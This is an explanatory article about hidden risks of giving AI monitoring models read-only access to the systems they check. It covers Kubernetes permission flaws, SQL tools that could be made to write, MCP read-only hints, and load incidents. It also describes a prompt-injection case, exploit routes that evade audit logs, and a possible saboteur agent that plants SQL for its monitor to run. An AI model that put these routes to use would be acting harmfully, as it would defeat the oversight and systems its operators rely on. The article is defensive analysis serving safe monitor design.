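# Hidden risks of read-only access for AI monitoring models

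## What read-only access means and why it is thought safe

A monitoring model, or monitor, is an AI model that reviews the actions of another AI agent, called the agent under review, and reports or blocks what looks wrong. An agent here is a language model that works through tools. It runs a command, searches a mailbox or edits a file, then reads the result and chooses the next step. For each case, the monitor returns a verdict, either a word such as "approve" or "flag" or a score, with or without written reasons. Some monitors can also inspect the systems where the agent worked. The people who grant this access often make it read-only because they think reading does no harm.

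A monitor's basic input is the transcript. The monitor prompt in *Telling FIBS* (2026), a study of detecting sabotage by AI agents, contains the user's task, followed by the agent's messages, its tool calls with their arguments, and the tools' results. OpenAI's monitor for its internal coding agents receives similar material and, according to the trade outlet IT Brief, also receives the agents' chains of thought, the reasoning text a model writes before answering.

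A transcript may not settle whether an agent's claim is true. The agent wrote part of it, and the tool results cover only what the agent chose to look at before it stopped. One developer who took part in *Human oversight of agentic systems in practice* (2026) described agents that mention classes (named units of code) that do not exist in the codebase. Such a mention can seem plausible in the transcript, and a reader would have to open the repository to discover the error. For code changes, one possible remedy listed in *When Agents Act Unwatched* (2026) is for a human to read the actual diff, the line-by-line record of what changed, instead of the agent's summary.

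In a hypothetical case, a company that runs a web shop asks a coding agent to stop the checkout page from timing out. The agent edits the code, runs a deployment script and reports that it changed only the timeout setting, that the new version is running on every machine, and that errors have fallen. The transcript shows the agent starting the script, but not everything the script changed. The agent based its claim about errors on a search of two minutes of logs.

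The company therefore gives its monitor a viewer role, a set of permissions to read but not change data, on three systems: the code repository, the service's log store, and the cluster of machines that runs the service. The cluster runs on Kubernetes, a widely used system for managing groups of machines. The monitor can then compare the diff with the report, check which version each machine runs, and count the errors over a whole day. A monitor at another company might read a customer database or a cloud provider's interface for the same reason.

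### What a look at the system adds

Setia, Neekhra and Gupta (2026), in *Widening Harm Evaluation Coverage with a Judge That Reads the World*, measured the gain from read-only access. They kept the judging model and its list of harms fixed and varied only what the judge could observe. One judge read the transcript. The other had no transcript but could inspect the environment the agent left behind, using read-only tools. Both returned a verdict on 127 cases of real harm. They both caught 66 of these, only the environment judge caught another 33, only the transcript judge caught 10, and neither caught the remaining 18. In most of the 10 cases that only the transcript judge caught, the agent had gone along with a harmful instruction but had not changed the environment, so there was nothing to inspect.

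The transcript judge also seemed easier to mislead. Adding a preamble that described the work as authorised reduced its catches from 4 of 6 to 1 of 6, even though the agent's action and its result were identical. The judge without a transcript caught all 6 either way. Six runs per condition are too few for statistical significance, and Setia and colleagues claim only the direction of the effect. The inspecting judge also raised more false alarms on 86 harmless cases, 14 compared with 6 without inspection. They do not propose it as a live monitor, because continuous use would be expensive and its results vary between runs.

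Access also helps judges of ordinary task success. *AJ-Bench* (Shi, Wang and colleagues, 2026) gave judges tools for searching the web and inspecting files, databases and office documents. It scored them by F1, which runs from 0 to 100 and falls when a judge misses true cases or reports false ones. With tools, GPT-5 mini rose from 59.0 to 72.4 and DeepSeek V3.2 from 64.5 to 77.3. Scores rose further when judges were allowed more turns, which gives monitor designers a reason to permit more reading. In *OpenComputer* (2026), a fixed program that read the exact state of applications matched human verdicts on 113 of 120 tasks, while a language-model judge matched 95. The two judges differed both in kind and in what they read, so this comparison is weaker evidence about the effect of access.

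### What the words "read-only" promise

Read-only access permits only the operations that a system classes as reading. It is usually justified by least privilege, the rule that a person's or program's account gets only the permissions its task needs. Christodorescu, Fernandes and colleagues (2025), in *Systems Security Foundations for Agentic Computing*, explain why this rule is hard to apply to AI agents. An agent told to comment on issue 745 in GitLab, a site for managing code, needs to write in one comment box and should have no other access there. If the user then asks for a summary of the same issue, the agent needs different permissions, which nobody could have known before the request.

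A monitor has the same difficulty, because the logs it needs depend on what the agent under review claims. An administrator who wants every possible claim checked has to grant a broad viewer role in advance. Such broad access seems acceptable because people believe reading is harmless.

The belief that read-only access is safe combines three separate claims: the permission is labeled "read", the request changes nothing in the system that answers it, and nothing bad follows from what the reader learns. When the administrator of the web shop assigns the viewer role, they can be certain only of the label.

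A checker labelled read-only may still be able to change the system it inspects. In *StateAct* (2026), a system for agents that operate computers, a separate checker inspects the machine before the agent may finish. The checker can read files, query web pages and run shell commands, but it cannot make changes through the editor. A shell can ordinarily write files too, so blocking the editor does not by itself make the checker read-only. *VeriCUA* (2026) describes a checker called the Probe that works in the live graphical environment where the agent acted. Written instructions limit the Probe to inspecting. Each round of checks starts from the state that the last round left, so the effects of an accidental click in one round would become part of the evidence for the next.

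### "Safe" requests in the HTTP standard

The most widely used definition of a harmless read comes from HTTP, the protocol browsers and other programs use to make requests to servers. Kubernetes and most cloud services take their commands through it. Every request names a method, such as GET, which asks for data, or DELETE, which asks the server to remove something. *HTTP Semantics*, the standard also known as RFC 9110, calls a method "safe" if its defined meaning is essentially read-only: the client does not request or expect any change of state on the server (Fielding, Nottingham and Reschke, 2022; full text in Varnish Cache's *rfc9110 Varnish source references*). GET, HEAD, OPTIONS and TRACE qualify.

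This definition covers only what the client asks for. The standard expressly allows a server to handle a safe request in ways that are potentially harmful, are not entirely read-only, or have side effects, meaning changes beyond the return of data. The request still counts as safe because the client did not request the extra behaviour and "cannot be held accountable for it". The standard gives the example of access logs. Most servers add a line to a log for every request, and the request is still safe even if the log fills the disk and the server fails. Another example is a click on a web advertisement, which is a safe request even though it often charges the advertiser.

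A third example is closer to a monitor's work. Some web software puts commands into addresses, such as "page?do=delete". The standard requires the owner of such a page to disable the command when the request uses a safe method, because otherwise a program that follows every link to build a search index would delete things. Safe methods are meant to let automated programs fetch pages without causing harm. This works only if owners follow the rule, and a monitor cannot tell from the "safe" label whether they have.

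The convention goes back at least to the HTTP/1.0 standard, which says that GET and HEAD should never request any action other than retrieval, in a passage reproduced in Connected: Internet Encyclopedia's *Safe Methods*. Some requests that change nothing also lack the "safe" label. For example, programs can send searches by POST, a method that the standard does not class as safe. *The HTTP QUERY Method* (2025), a draft from the internet's standards body, the IETF, would add a method for such searches that is defined as safe.

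A search through a year of logs can occupy a server for a long time without changing anything. The standard says only that "reasonable use" of a safe method is not expected to place an unusual burden on the server. MDN's reference guide *Safe (HTTP Methods)* goes further and wrongly concludes that a client that requests no change will not create unnecessary load.

### The case for harmlessness

The argument for giving a monitor broad read-only access rests on three premises:

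1. Reads change nothing.
2. Reads cost others nothing.
3. What the monitor learns does no harm unless it can also write or send.

If all of them hold, the worst the web shop's monitor can do is return a bad verdict. It might approve a faulty change or block a good one, but it could not break the checkout page directly. This is a strong argument for read-only access, since the company then gets better verdicts for almost no added risk.

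The premises need separate support because each can fail while the others hold. The HTTP definition supports the first with a convention about intent and the second with an expectation about reasonable use, but neither is a guarantee. Kubernetes, for instance, has had a permission labelled as a read that let its holder run commands. The third premise is the most intuitive, since a reader who cannot act on anything seems to pose no threat, but a password found in a log can give a reader write access.

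Some designers of monitors already apply a version of the third premise to the agents under review. The prompt in *Telling FIBS* instructs the monitor that "exploration and reading are expected" and that it should judge actions and their consequences. The prompt in *Back to Basics* (2026), written for monitors of coding agents, is stricter. It lists both unnecessary attempts to access sensitive data and attempts to transmit it as signs of malicious intent.

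### An audit that lets reads pass

Shavit's paper *Least-Privilege Auditing of Agent Tool Calls with Intent Graphs and Reasoning-Guided Escalation* (November 2026) gives the clearest recent statement of the third premise. The paper concerns prompt injection, in which an agent follows text in the data it reads as if that text were an instruction. In Shavit's defence, before the agent has read anything, a language model sees the user's request and the list of available tools. It writes a plan that lists which tools the task needs, which argument values the request already fixes, and which steps must precede others. Ordinary code then checks each tool call against the plan, in a median of 5.7 microseconds.

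In one test case, a user asks who else is invited to a networking event. The agent opens the calendar entry, which contains a planted instruction to email an outside address, and tries to send the email. The plan lists only calendar and contact lookups, so the audit blocks the email.

Plans leave things out, and the audit then stops legitimate work. Of the 73 harmless calls that the full audit flagged in one run, 32 only looked up the user's own data. Shavit therefore sorted by hand the 69 tools in AgentDojo, the public set of test tasks used in the paper. He counted 44 as local reads, which look at the user's own mail, calendar, files, chats, travel or bank records, and 24 as writes or outward actions. The remaining tool fetches a web page. He called it an external read and kept it under audit, because the address it requests can carry data out. Local reads are not audited, on the reasoning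 that "an injected read does no harm unless the agent then writes or sends something".

Shavit tested this on 76 tasks by replaying logs of an older agent, a version of GPT-4o from May 2024. He measured attack success at the attacker's first call of any kind and at the first call that is not a local read, which he calls the harmful step. An attack counts as successful if the original agent fell for it and the audit would have let that call through.

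| Policy | Attack success, first call | Attack success, harmful step | Harmless tasks blocked |
|---|---|---|---|
| No defence | 45.7% | 45.7% | – |
| Full audit | 3.3% | 2.0% | 31.1% |
| Full audit, local reads pass | 11.4% | 2.0% | 23.2% |
| Full audit, local reads and web fetches pass | 14.9% | 5.8% | 17.5% |
| Tool and argument checks only, local reads pass | 13.4% | 4.3% | 8.8% |

Letting local reads through saved a good deal of legitimate work and left success at the harmful step at 2.0%. But the harmful-step measure excludes local reads by definition, so it could not have counted any harm they did. Because Shavit introduced this measure after seeing that the exemption changed which call came first, he reports both measures. The unchanged 2.0% supports the narrower claim that, in these logs, letting reads through did not help an attacker get a write past the audit, even though a read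 that passes counts as a finished step in the plan and can unlock later steps.

The web-page tool complicates the premise, because a person would call fetching a page a read, yet exempting the tool nearly tripled attack success at the harmful step. Shavit concedes that an attack would evade the policy if it leaked data through reads alone or through a tool wrongly classed as a local read. He also ran a small live pilot with GPT-5.2, which followed the planted instruction in 0 of 20 runs even without a defence, so his security figures describe older agents that are more susceptible to planted instructions.

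Shavit's agents were personal assistants, and two differences matter when applying his reasoning to monitors. First, a local read in AgentDojo returns data that belongs to the user who gave the task, while the viewer role in the web shop covers whatever the whole company has put in its logs, code and cluster settings. Second, Shavit's assistant can finish a lookup without contacting anyone except its user, but a monitor's job is to send a verdict. The web shop's monitor cannot edit the code or restart the service, but it attaches written reasons to each flag, and the coding agent reads them so it can try again.

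## Reads that change the system being read

A request labelled "read" can change a system if its permission allows more than reading, or if the operation alters the data it returns. A tool may also be described as read-only when it isn't, and some equipment malfunctions when queried. These cases contradict the premise that reads change nothing, which is where the case for harmlessness begins. The evidence comes from ordinary monitoring software, database tools for AI agents, a browser add-on and factory networks. None of it involves an AI monitor, although a monitor with a broad viewer role could send the same kinds of request.

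### A read permission that could run commands

Kubernetes, the system that manages the web shop's machines in the earlier example, calls each machine a node. Programs on a node run in containers, isolated packages that hold a program and the files it needs. A program called the kubelet starts and supervises the containers on each node. It also answers outside requests to list the running containers, return their logs, report on the node's health, or run a command inside any container.

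Kubernetes permissions pair a verb with a resource. "Get" on an application's logs lets an account read them, while running a command in a container normally requires "create". An administrator who glances at a role with only "get" may therefore conclude that it is read-only.

Helton, a security researcher, found that this conclusion was wrong for a resource called nodes/proxy, which covers most of the kubelet's functions. Vendors of monitoring tools routinely asked for "get" on nodes/proxy because they needed data from the kubelet and no narrower permission was generally available. Helton searched public Helm charts, the packages that administrators use to install software on Kubernetes, and found 69 that use the resource, including charts for Datadog, Elastic and Grafana. Some charts use the permission only if the administrator turns on an optional feature.

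An account with this "get" permission could run commands because of the way the kubelet classifies requests:

1. The caller asks the kubelet to run a command and opens a WebSocket, a connection that stays open and carries data both ways. The WebSocket standard requires the caller to begin with an HTTP GET request.
2. The kubelet translates the HTTP method into a Kubernetes verb. POST becomes "create" and GET becomes "get".
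3. The kubelet looks for the matching resource. The function that runs commands has no resource of its own, so it falls under nodes/proxy.
4. The kubelet asks the cluster whether the account may "get" nodes/proxy. The answer is yes, and the kubelet opens the connection.
5. The command runs. The kubelet never checks whether the account also has "create".

Helton confirmed the cause by sending the kubelet the same command twice from one account, once as a POST request and once over a WebSocket. The kubelet refused the POST request because the account lacked the "create" permission, but it accepted the WebSocket. The HTTP method described only how the connection opened, yet the kubelet used it to decide what the caller could do afterwards.

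An attacker who holds the permission and can reach the kubelet over the network can run commands in any container on that node, including the privileged ones that Kubernetes depends on. Helton describes how the attacker could then take over the whole cluster. The cluster's audit log would not record the commands, because a central service called the API server writes that log and a direct connection to the kubelet bypasses that service. In Helton's test, the log recorded the permission check but not the command that followed.

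If the web shop gave its monitor this permission, the monitor could alter the checkout containers it was supposed to inspect, provided it also had a network route to the kubelet and a tool that can open a WebSocket. A monitor that can only search logs has no such tool, but one with a shell, like the checker in *StateAct*, might have everything it needs.

### The dispute over the Kubernetes fix

Helton reported the problem to the Kubernetes security team on 1 November 2025. On 23 January 2026 the team replied that the behaviour was "working as intended" and that it would not assign a CVE, an entry in the public catalogue of software vulnerabilities. Helton published his findings three days later and included the reply.

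The team agreed that nodes/proxy was risky but objected to the proposed patch. The patch would have to single out the command function in both the kubelet and the API server, and require both "get" and "create" for it. The team considered this logic brittle and possibly incomplete. It preferred to give monitoring tools narrower permissions so they would no longer need nodes/proxy.

Helton answered that Kubernetes had already fixed a similar problem. When its command-line program switched to WebSockets, the API server also began to authorise commands in containers as "get". The developers called this an unexpected side effect, and version 1.35 added a second check for "create". Helton also argued that narrower permissions do not fix the cause, because anyone who still holds "get" on nodes/proxy can run commands.

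On 28 January 2026, the Kubernetes team added a warning to its documentation page on ways around the API server that "get" on nodes/proxy "is not a read-only permission". Version 1.36, released in April 2026, made the narrower permissions generally available, with separate resources for metrics, health checks, lists of running containers and several other functions. A monitoring tool can now read metrics without being able to run commands.

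Helton's objection still applies to existing accounts. For several functions, the kubelet checks the narrow permission first and then falls back to nodes/proxy so that older tools keep working. An account that already has nodes/proxy therefore keeps all its access after an upgrade to version 1.36. To remove that access, an administrator has to find each role that grants nodes/proxy and replace that permission. The maintainers say only that they may eventually deprecate nodes/proxy for monitoring.

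The new list also omits the kubelet function that returns container logs, which are often what a monitor needs most. Every function missing from the list still requires nodes/proxy. The web shop can avoid this problem by having its monitor request logs through the API server, where Kubernetes has a separate permission for reading them.

### Operations that alter what they return

The Kubernetes permission allowed an operation that was clearly not a read, but some operations that people do call reads also have side effects.

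One example is a message queue, which holds tasks that one program leaves for another. The web shop's checkout page might add each paid order to a queue, from which a shipping program collects it. If the coding agent reports that no orders are stuck, a monitor could check by looking at the orders in the queue. In Amazon's queue service, looking at a message means receiving it. According to AWS's *Amazon SQS visibility timeout*, a received message stays in the queue but is temporarily hidden from other programs. It reappears after 30 seconds by default, according to AWS's *visibilityTimeout*, unless the receiving program deletes it first.

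Amazon designed the service this way to stop two workers from processing the same order, but the queue handles a monitor like any other worker. If the monitor receives ten orders, the shipping program cannot receive them for half a minute. If the monitor keeps checking, it can hide some of them again as soon as they reappear. A second monitor checking during this time would also find fewer orders than were waiting. No orders are lost, but the monitor's reads delay them and make the count misleading.

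In SQL, the language that most databases use, the SELECT command retrieves data. But a SELECT can also change data, because it can call functions, which are small programs stored in the database that can write to it. A filter that looks only at the first word of a query will therefore let some writes through.

Node.js Security's *How to Bypass Access Control in PostgreSQL in Simple PSQL MCP Server* describes this failure in a tool that lets AI agents query PostgreSQL, a widely used database. The tool filtered the text of each query to keep access read-only, but an attacker could get past the filter by calling PostgreSQL functions. Amazon Web Services (AWS) made a related mistake in its own PostgreSQL tool, which checked queries against a list of forbidden inputs. AWS's *CVE-2026-85787* (2026) discloses that the list was incomplete and that crafted SQL could modify data despite the read-only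 setting. A separate write-up with the same title identifies a missing entry as set_config(), a function that changes database settings. AWS corrected the list in version 1.1.7.

Web links caused a similar problem in 2005. Google had released Web Accelerator, a program that fetched the pages behind links before the user clicked them, so that they would seem to load faster. Soon afterwards, users of Backpack, a web application for organising notes, reported that their pages were disappearing. The makers of Backpack explained the cause in Signal v. Noise's *Google Web Accelerator* (2005). Some of the application's links carried out commands such as "delete this" when a browser requested them with GET, and the accelerator requested them all. It also bypassed the "Are you sure?" boxes, because the browser showed them only when a person clicked.

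Commenters on the post described other effects. One had lost sales leads from a company database. Another could not stay logged in to his web mail because the accelerator kept fetching the sign-out link. A third had built systems that locked a record when someone requested it for editing, so that nobody else could request it. He expected a program that fetched every link to lock everything.

A monitor that inspects an administration site through a browser would behave much like the accelerator. It would log in with a valid account and open links to find out what was behind them. Unlike the accelerator, a language model can read the word "delete" on a link and avoid that link, but it is less likely to notice that an ordinary "open" link also locks the record.

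### Tools that declare themselves read-only

Many AI agents reach databases and files through the Model Context Protocol (MCP), a standard for connecting language models to tools. Programs called MCP servers offer the tools, and since March 2025 they have been able to attach annotations describing how each tool behaves. One annotation, readOnlyHint, declares that a tool does not modify its environment. An administrator who wants a monitor to have only read-only tools might choose the ones with this annotation.

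| Annotation | Meaning when true | Default |
|---|---|---|
| readOnlyHint | The tool does not modify its environment | False |
| destructiveHint | The tool's changes may be destructive and not merely additive | True |
| idempotentHint | A client can safely repeat a call with the same arguments | False |
| openWorldHint | The tool deals with an open set of outside entities | True |

By default, a tool without annotations counts as one that can write and destroy data. But the server's author sets the annotations, and they do nothing to prevent a write. The maintainers of the Model Context Protocol (2026) warn that a server can declare a tool read-only and still delete the user's files. The specification therefore calls every annotation a hint and requires clients to treat hints as untrusted unless they come from a trusted server.

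The designers argued about whether such hints were useful. Justin Spahr-Summers, one of the protocol's creators, asked how a client could use a flag it could not trust. Basil Hosmer argued that clients should ignore all annotations from untrusted servers. The designers kept the hints and let each client decide how much weight to give them. A client might skip asking the user for approval if a trusted server marks a tool as read-only. *Class ToolAnnotations*, the Model Context Protocol's official programming guide, is firmer about untrusted servers and tells clients never to base decisions about tool use on their annotations.

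Even a trustworthy author can get the annotation wrong. The annotation also describes a whole tool, but the tool's effect may depend on the request. A tool that runs any SQL it receives may read in one call and write in the next. The group that now reviews the annotations plans to discuss whether clients should evaluate some of them at runtime. For now, the maintainers advise developers who need a guarantee to rely on enforced controls, such as network restrictions or a sandbox (a closed-off environment that limits what a program can reach).

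Anthropic, the AI company that introduced MCP, made such a mistake in its example server for PostgreSQL. It released the server in November 2024, before the annotations existed, and described it as read-only. To prevent writes, the server ran each query inside a read-only transaction, a group of database statements during which PostgreSQL rejects changes to data. The server closed the transaction when the query finished.

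Datadog Security Labs' *MCP vulnerability case study* (2025) explains how a caller could defeat this protection. The server's database library accepted several statements in a single piece of text, so a caller could send a statement that ended the read-only transaction, followed by one that changed data. PostgreSQL ran the second statement because the restriction was no longer in force. The Datadog researchers deleted every table in a test database this way. PostgreSQL refused the deletion when they sent it by itself.

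An independent researcher reported the flaw to Anthropic eight days after the first release. Datadog reported it again on 1 April 2025 and supplied a patch. Zed Industries, which maintained its own copy of the server, received the patch on 9 April and applied it that day. Anthropic corrected its source code and retired the server on 29 May, but the packages people downloaded remained unpatched. In August 2025 Datadog still counted about 21,000 downloads a week from the main package site.

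Datadog recommends connecting such a server through a database account that lacks permission to write. This would have prevented the deletion, but a caller could still have stopped other users from reading data. The caller could end the transaction and set a time limit of one millisecond for queries on that database connection. Because the server kept connections open and reused them for later calls, other people's queries on that connection would then fail if they took longer, until it had been idle for ten seconds and the server discarded it.

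The consequences are worse if the tool's account has too many permissions. In September 2026, AWS's *CVE-2026-87911* (2026) disclosed another flaw in Amazon's PostgreSQL tool. In its default read-only mode, the tool could be made to run operating system commands on the machine hosting the database. This worked only on databases customers managed themselves, and only if the tool's account was a superuser or had explicit permission to run programs. Version 1.1.7 fixed this flaw too.

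The attacker didn't need an account, because they could place the harmful SQL in content that the tool processed while an authorised user was working with it. A monitor reads a lot of content written by the agent under review, so an agent trying to cause damage would have many places to leave similar SQL. Nobody appears to have demonstrated this attack against a monitor.

### Equipment that malfunctions when queried

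Factories, power stations and pipelines use computers to control physical machinery. Some of these computers respond badly to a simple query, even one that contains no command. The US National Institute of Standards and Technology's *Guide to Operational Technology (OT) Security* (2023) describes two accidents caused by ping sweeps. A ping sweep sends a short message to each address on a network to find out which devices reply.

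The first accident happened on a network that controlled nine-foot robotic arms. One arm's controller was in standby mode, but when someone ran the sweep, the arm became active and swung through 180 degrees. In the other accident, a sweep to inventory connected devices at a chip factory froze the system that controlled production, and $50,000 worth of silicon wafers was lost.

NIST also describes consultants hired to test the security of a gas utility's office network, who strayed into a section connected to the pipeline controls. Their test locked up the control system, and the utility could not send gas through its pipelines for four hours. This is weaker evidence that reads can disrupt a system, since a security test may involve much more than queries.

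NIST's source for each of the three accidents dates from 2005, and later equipment may be sturdier. In a more recent test of 38 devices for energy systems, active scanning caused a problem in only one, and restarting that device fixed it. But the weakness has not disappeared. In a lab exercise described in Northwest State's *Nmap*, college students scan an industrial controller because the scan is expected to crash it.

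NIST's advice depends on whether a monitoring tool sends traffic of its own. A passive scan only watches the traffic that devices already exchange, so it cannot disturb a fragile device with a query. However, it often takes days, misses devices that send no traffic, and generally cannot inspect encrypted traffic. An active scan sends queries to devices. NIST urges extreme caution with active scans on a working industrial network and recommends running them during planned outages whenever possible.

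A ping is unlikely to make the web shop's servers fail. The risk is greater when a company gives a monitor a shell on a network with industrial equipment. A monitor asked whether every machine runs the new software might reasonably start by scanning the network for machines. Like the people who made the inventory at the chip factory, it would only be trying to find out what was there.

### Faulty systems or risky reads?

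One could accept all these cases and still hold that reading is harmless. The kubelet omitted a check, Anthropic's server let callers end its transaction, and the robot's controller should have tolerated a ping. Sivonen (2005) took this view of Web Accelerator on a mailing list for web standards, calling links that delete things "objectively wrong" under the HTTP standard and holding that Google was free to follow them. On this view, the owners should repair their systems, and nobody has reason to distrust read-only access in general.

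The repairs that followed many of the reports support this argument. *Google Web Accelerator* (Deaton, 2005) quotes a statement from Google that the accelerator did not prefetch encrypted pages or links with a question mark in the address, which often carry commands. Serious flaws may also be fairly uncommon. Akamai, a web infrastructure company, examined about 300 official MCP servers with an automated tool and found vulnerabilities in the servers of three widely used projects. However, an automated review can miss flaws, and Akamai regards poor checking between servers and the systems behind them as a common theme.

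The argument does not cover every case. A queue that hides received messages is working as its designers intended, and the Kubernetes team said nodes/proxy was too. Owners have no reason to repair behaviour they do not consider a fault. Even the rule about web links left room for disagreement, because the HTTP standard of the time said that GET "should not" perform actions. Willison (2005) pointed out in *Fighting RFCs with RFCs* that the standards define this phrase to allow exceptions. Links that performed actions were also extremely common regardless of the standard, according to a reply to Sivonen in *A thought* on the WHATWG mailing list.

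To a monitor's operator, blame also matters less than what they can verify before granting access. The operator usually did not build the systems the monitor will read. If one of those systems has a fault, the monitor can trigger it on its first day, long before anyone reports it.

Reading the permission's name is the simplest check, but in the Kubernetes case the name was misleading. Reading the documentation works better. An operator who read Amazon's page about queues would learn that receiving a message hides it. But the explicit warning about nodes/proxy appeared only after Helton published.

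An operator who also attempted a write to see whether the system refused it would have been falsely reassured in both of the main cases. The kubelet refused to run a command when Helton sent the request by POST, and PostgreSQL refused the deletion when the Datadog researchers sent it alone. To expose the flaw, the operator would have had to know about the WebSocket route or the combined statements, and so would already have known about the flaw. A refusal is evidence only about the request that was sent, and other routes to the same change remain untested.

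This uncertainty is easier to manage with ordinary monitoring software, which sends much the same requests every day. The operator can run those requests in a test system and confirm that nothing changes. A monitor built on a language model writes its own queries and chooses each step after seeing the last result, so the operator cannot list its requests beforehand.

A similar change in readers caused the trouble in 2005. David Heinemeier Hansson, one of Backpack's developers, argued in a comment under the Signal v. Noise post that pages behind a login had been safe because a human always chose what to click. The delete links did no harm as long as people clicked them only when they wanted to delete something. Then a program began to use the same accounts and follow links automatically. A company makes the same kind of change when it gives a monitor an account designed for staff.

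Operators can still verify some limits in advance if the system holding the data enforces them. In both of its 2026 bulletins, AWS recommends a dedicated database account that can only connect and select from the tables it needs. The database then applies the limit to any SQL that reaches it, including queries that get past the tool's own filter. An operator can inspect the account and list everything it may do. The list has to include the functions the account may call, since a SELECT can write through them. It does not cover shared connection settings, which Datadog was able to change without any right to alter data.

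This makes fixed checks much easier for the web shop to trust than open-ended searches. The company can write fixed requests that fetch the diff, check which version each machine runs and count the errors in a day of logs. It can test each request and grant only the permissions those requests need. It cannot do the same for an instruction to look around until the agent's claim is settled, although the judges in *AJ-Bench* scored better when they had more turns. For that kind of search, the company can give the monitor a snapshot, a copy of the data from one moment, instead of access to the live system. Otherwise it has to accept that a read may change something, and in the Kubernetes case the cluster's audit log would not have recorded the command.

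## Load, rate limits and alerts caused by reads

A read that changes nothing still uses processor time, memory and network capacity that other programs may need at the same time. The second premise in the case for harmlessness, that reads take nothing from others, therefore depends on how many reads arrive and how much work each one causes. Reads can also take up people's time, because security teams set up alerts for unusual reading and someone has to investigate each one. Most of the evidence again comes from ordinary monitoring software, and some comes from AI agents that were not monitors.

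### OpenAI's outage of December 2024

On 11 December 2024, a new monitoring tool disrupted all of OpenAI's services, including ChatGPT, for more than four hours, according to OpenAI's *API, ChatGPT & Sora Facing Issues*. The tool was ordinary telemetry software, which collects measurements from machines, not an AI monitor.

OpenAI runs hundreds of Kubernetes clusters. Each has a control plane, which manages the machines, and a data plane, which runs the programs that serve customers. People and programs inspect or change the cluster through the control plane's API servers. The data plane can mostly keep running without the control plane, but OpenAI's programs relied on the control plane for DNS, which translates program names into network addresses.

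The outage unfolded as follows, in Pacific time:

1. On 10 December, engineers installed the telemetry service on a staging cluster, which they use for tests, and saw no problems.
2. At 2:23 pm the next day they approved the change for general use. Between 2:51 and 3:20 it reached every cluster.
3. The service's configuration made every node run costly operations on the API servers. The cost of each operation grew with the size of the cluster, and thousands of nodes ran them at once. The API servers in most of the large clusters could not keep up.
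4. Alerts fired at 3:13. By 3:16 the engineers had found the cause, and the first customers were noticing trouble.
5. Saved DNS records had kept programs in contact with each other. As these records expired over about 20 minutes, programs lost contact, and the disruption peaked at 3:40.
6. To remove the telemetry service, the engineers needed the control plane, which the overload had locked them out of. They shrank clusters, blocked network access to the administrative interface and added API servers until they could get in. The first cluster recovered at 4:36 and the last at 7:38.

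OpenAI's engineers had checked how much processor time and memory the telemetry service would use, but not the load it would put on the API servers. The staging cluster was too small to reveal the problem. *Quick takes on the recent OpenAI public incident write-up* points out that software can pass every functional test and still cause an overload that appears only in production. This makes the second premise harder to test than the first. An operator can find out whether a request changes anything by sending it once, but can't tell from that how thousands of requests will affect the system together.

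An overactive monitor could cause a similar lockout, because switching it off may require access to the system it is overloading. OpenAI had no emergency route to its API servers and promised to build one.

OpenAI's write-up describes the operations as "resource-intensive Kubernetes API operations". It does not call them reads, but they probably were, since the service collected metrics. *Breaking down OpenAI's outage* (Mauskop, 2024) describes a typical request of this kind. Mauskop works for Render, a cloud hosting company whose own control planes failed in May 2024 because of a telemetry service. When such a service starts, the copy on each node may request a list of the pods (groups of one or more containers that run together) on that node. The cluster's database, etcd, does not sort pods by node, so the API server has to fetch every pod in the cluster and discard most of them. If the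 number of pods grows in proportion to the number of nodes, doubling the cluster doubles both the number of requests and the work per request, so the total work quadruples.

Mauskop also disputed part of OpenAI's explanation. He argued that DNS servers need the API server when they start, but not to answer each lookup. If OpenAI's setup resembled Render's, a few lines of configuration could have kept customers' requests working while the control plane was down. By his account, the telemetry caused the overload, but a separate weakness turned it into an outage for customers.

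Palark's *Who will win* documents a case in which the requests were definitely reads. A log collector ran on each of about 80 nodes in a customer's cluster, and each copy sent 60 list requests when it started. Each copy needed only the pods on its own node, at most 110, but etcd returned 7,130 in an operation that its log labelled "read-only range". After a routine restart of an API server, etcd's memory use almost tripled, and all the control plane machines restarted one after another.

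Palark solved the problem by queuing the requests. It also found that the API server could answer from a saved copy of the data instead of reading from etcd, which cut the time for one request from 337 to 117 milliseconds. Palark considered slightly old data good enough for monitoring. It may be too old for an AI monitor checking a deployment from a few seconds ago, because the saved copy might still show the previous version.

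Newer versions of Kubernetes handle large lists better. In a test of ten simultaneous list requests that each returned a gigabyte of data, a change to how the API server sends its answers cut memory use from 70–80 gigabytes to 3 (Kubernetes, 2025). Before this change, Kubernetes (2024) had warned that when one API server ran out of memory, the same requests would probably go to another and overload it too. Kubernetes also has a feature that shares capacity fairly between callers, but the project found that it protected processor time better than memory.

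### Shared rate limits

Cloud providers guard against overload by capping how many requests a caller or account may make in a given time (a rate limit) and refusing any above the cap (throttling). AWS's *Request throttling for the Amazon EC2 API* describes how Amazon does this for its virtual machines. Most kinds of read request have a "bucket" of 100 tokens. Each request takes one token, and Amazon adds 20 a second until the bucket is full. When the bucket is empty, requests fail. All programs that use the same account in the same region draw on the same bucket.

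In an invented example, the web shop's cloud account allows 20 requests a second for the status of its machines. The deployment system needs 8 a second, less than half the limit, while it releases a new version. Ten instances of the monitor are checking the work of ten agents, and each instance sends 2 requests a second. Total demand is 8 + 10 × 2 = 28, so the provider refuses 8 of every 28 requests, or about 29%. If the refusals fall at random, all eight of the deployment system's requests get through in only about one second out of 25.

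A full bucket of 100 tokens would delay the refusals for about 12 seconds, so a short burst of checks would do no harm. Once refusals begin, retries make them more frequent. If every caller repeats its refused requests a second later, demand rises to 36 requests a second and the provider refuses 44% of them. A second after that, demand reaches 44 and the provider refuses 55%. AWS therefore recommends that callers wait longer after each failure and add a random delay so that they do not all retry at once. Its software development kits do this automatically. Even with the retries spread out, the monitors and the deployment system still make 28 new requests a second to an account that allows 20.

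How much a monitor can hurt other programs depends on how the provider divides its limits. Amazon's service for adding and removing machines automatically is stricter than its virtual machine service, according to AWS's *How do I keep my Auto Scaling API calls from being throttled?*. Microsoft Azure gives each identity its own allowance, according to *Understand how Azure Resource Manager throttles requests*.

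| Service | Who shares a limit | Do reads use up the allowance for changes? |
|---|---|---|
| Amazon EC2 (virtual machines) | Every caller in the account and region | No, each kind of request has its own limit |
| Amazon EC2 Auto Scaling | Every caller in the account and region | Yes, all requests share one limit |
| Azure Resource Manager, newer system | Each identity has its own limit, and all identities share a cap 15 times as high | No, reads, writes and deletions have separate limits |

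On Azure, an administrator can prevent much of this harm by giving the ten monitors in the example one identity and the deployment system another. The monitors would then throttle only each other, unless all callers together reached the shared cap. But Microsoft calls reading metrics "a common cause of subscription throttling events" and advises customers to reconfigure monitoring applications that send too many GET requests.

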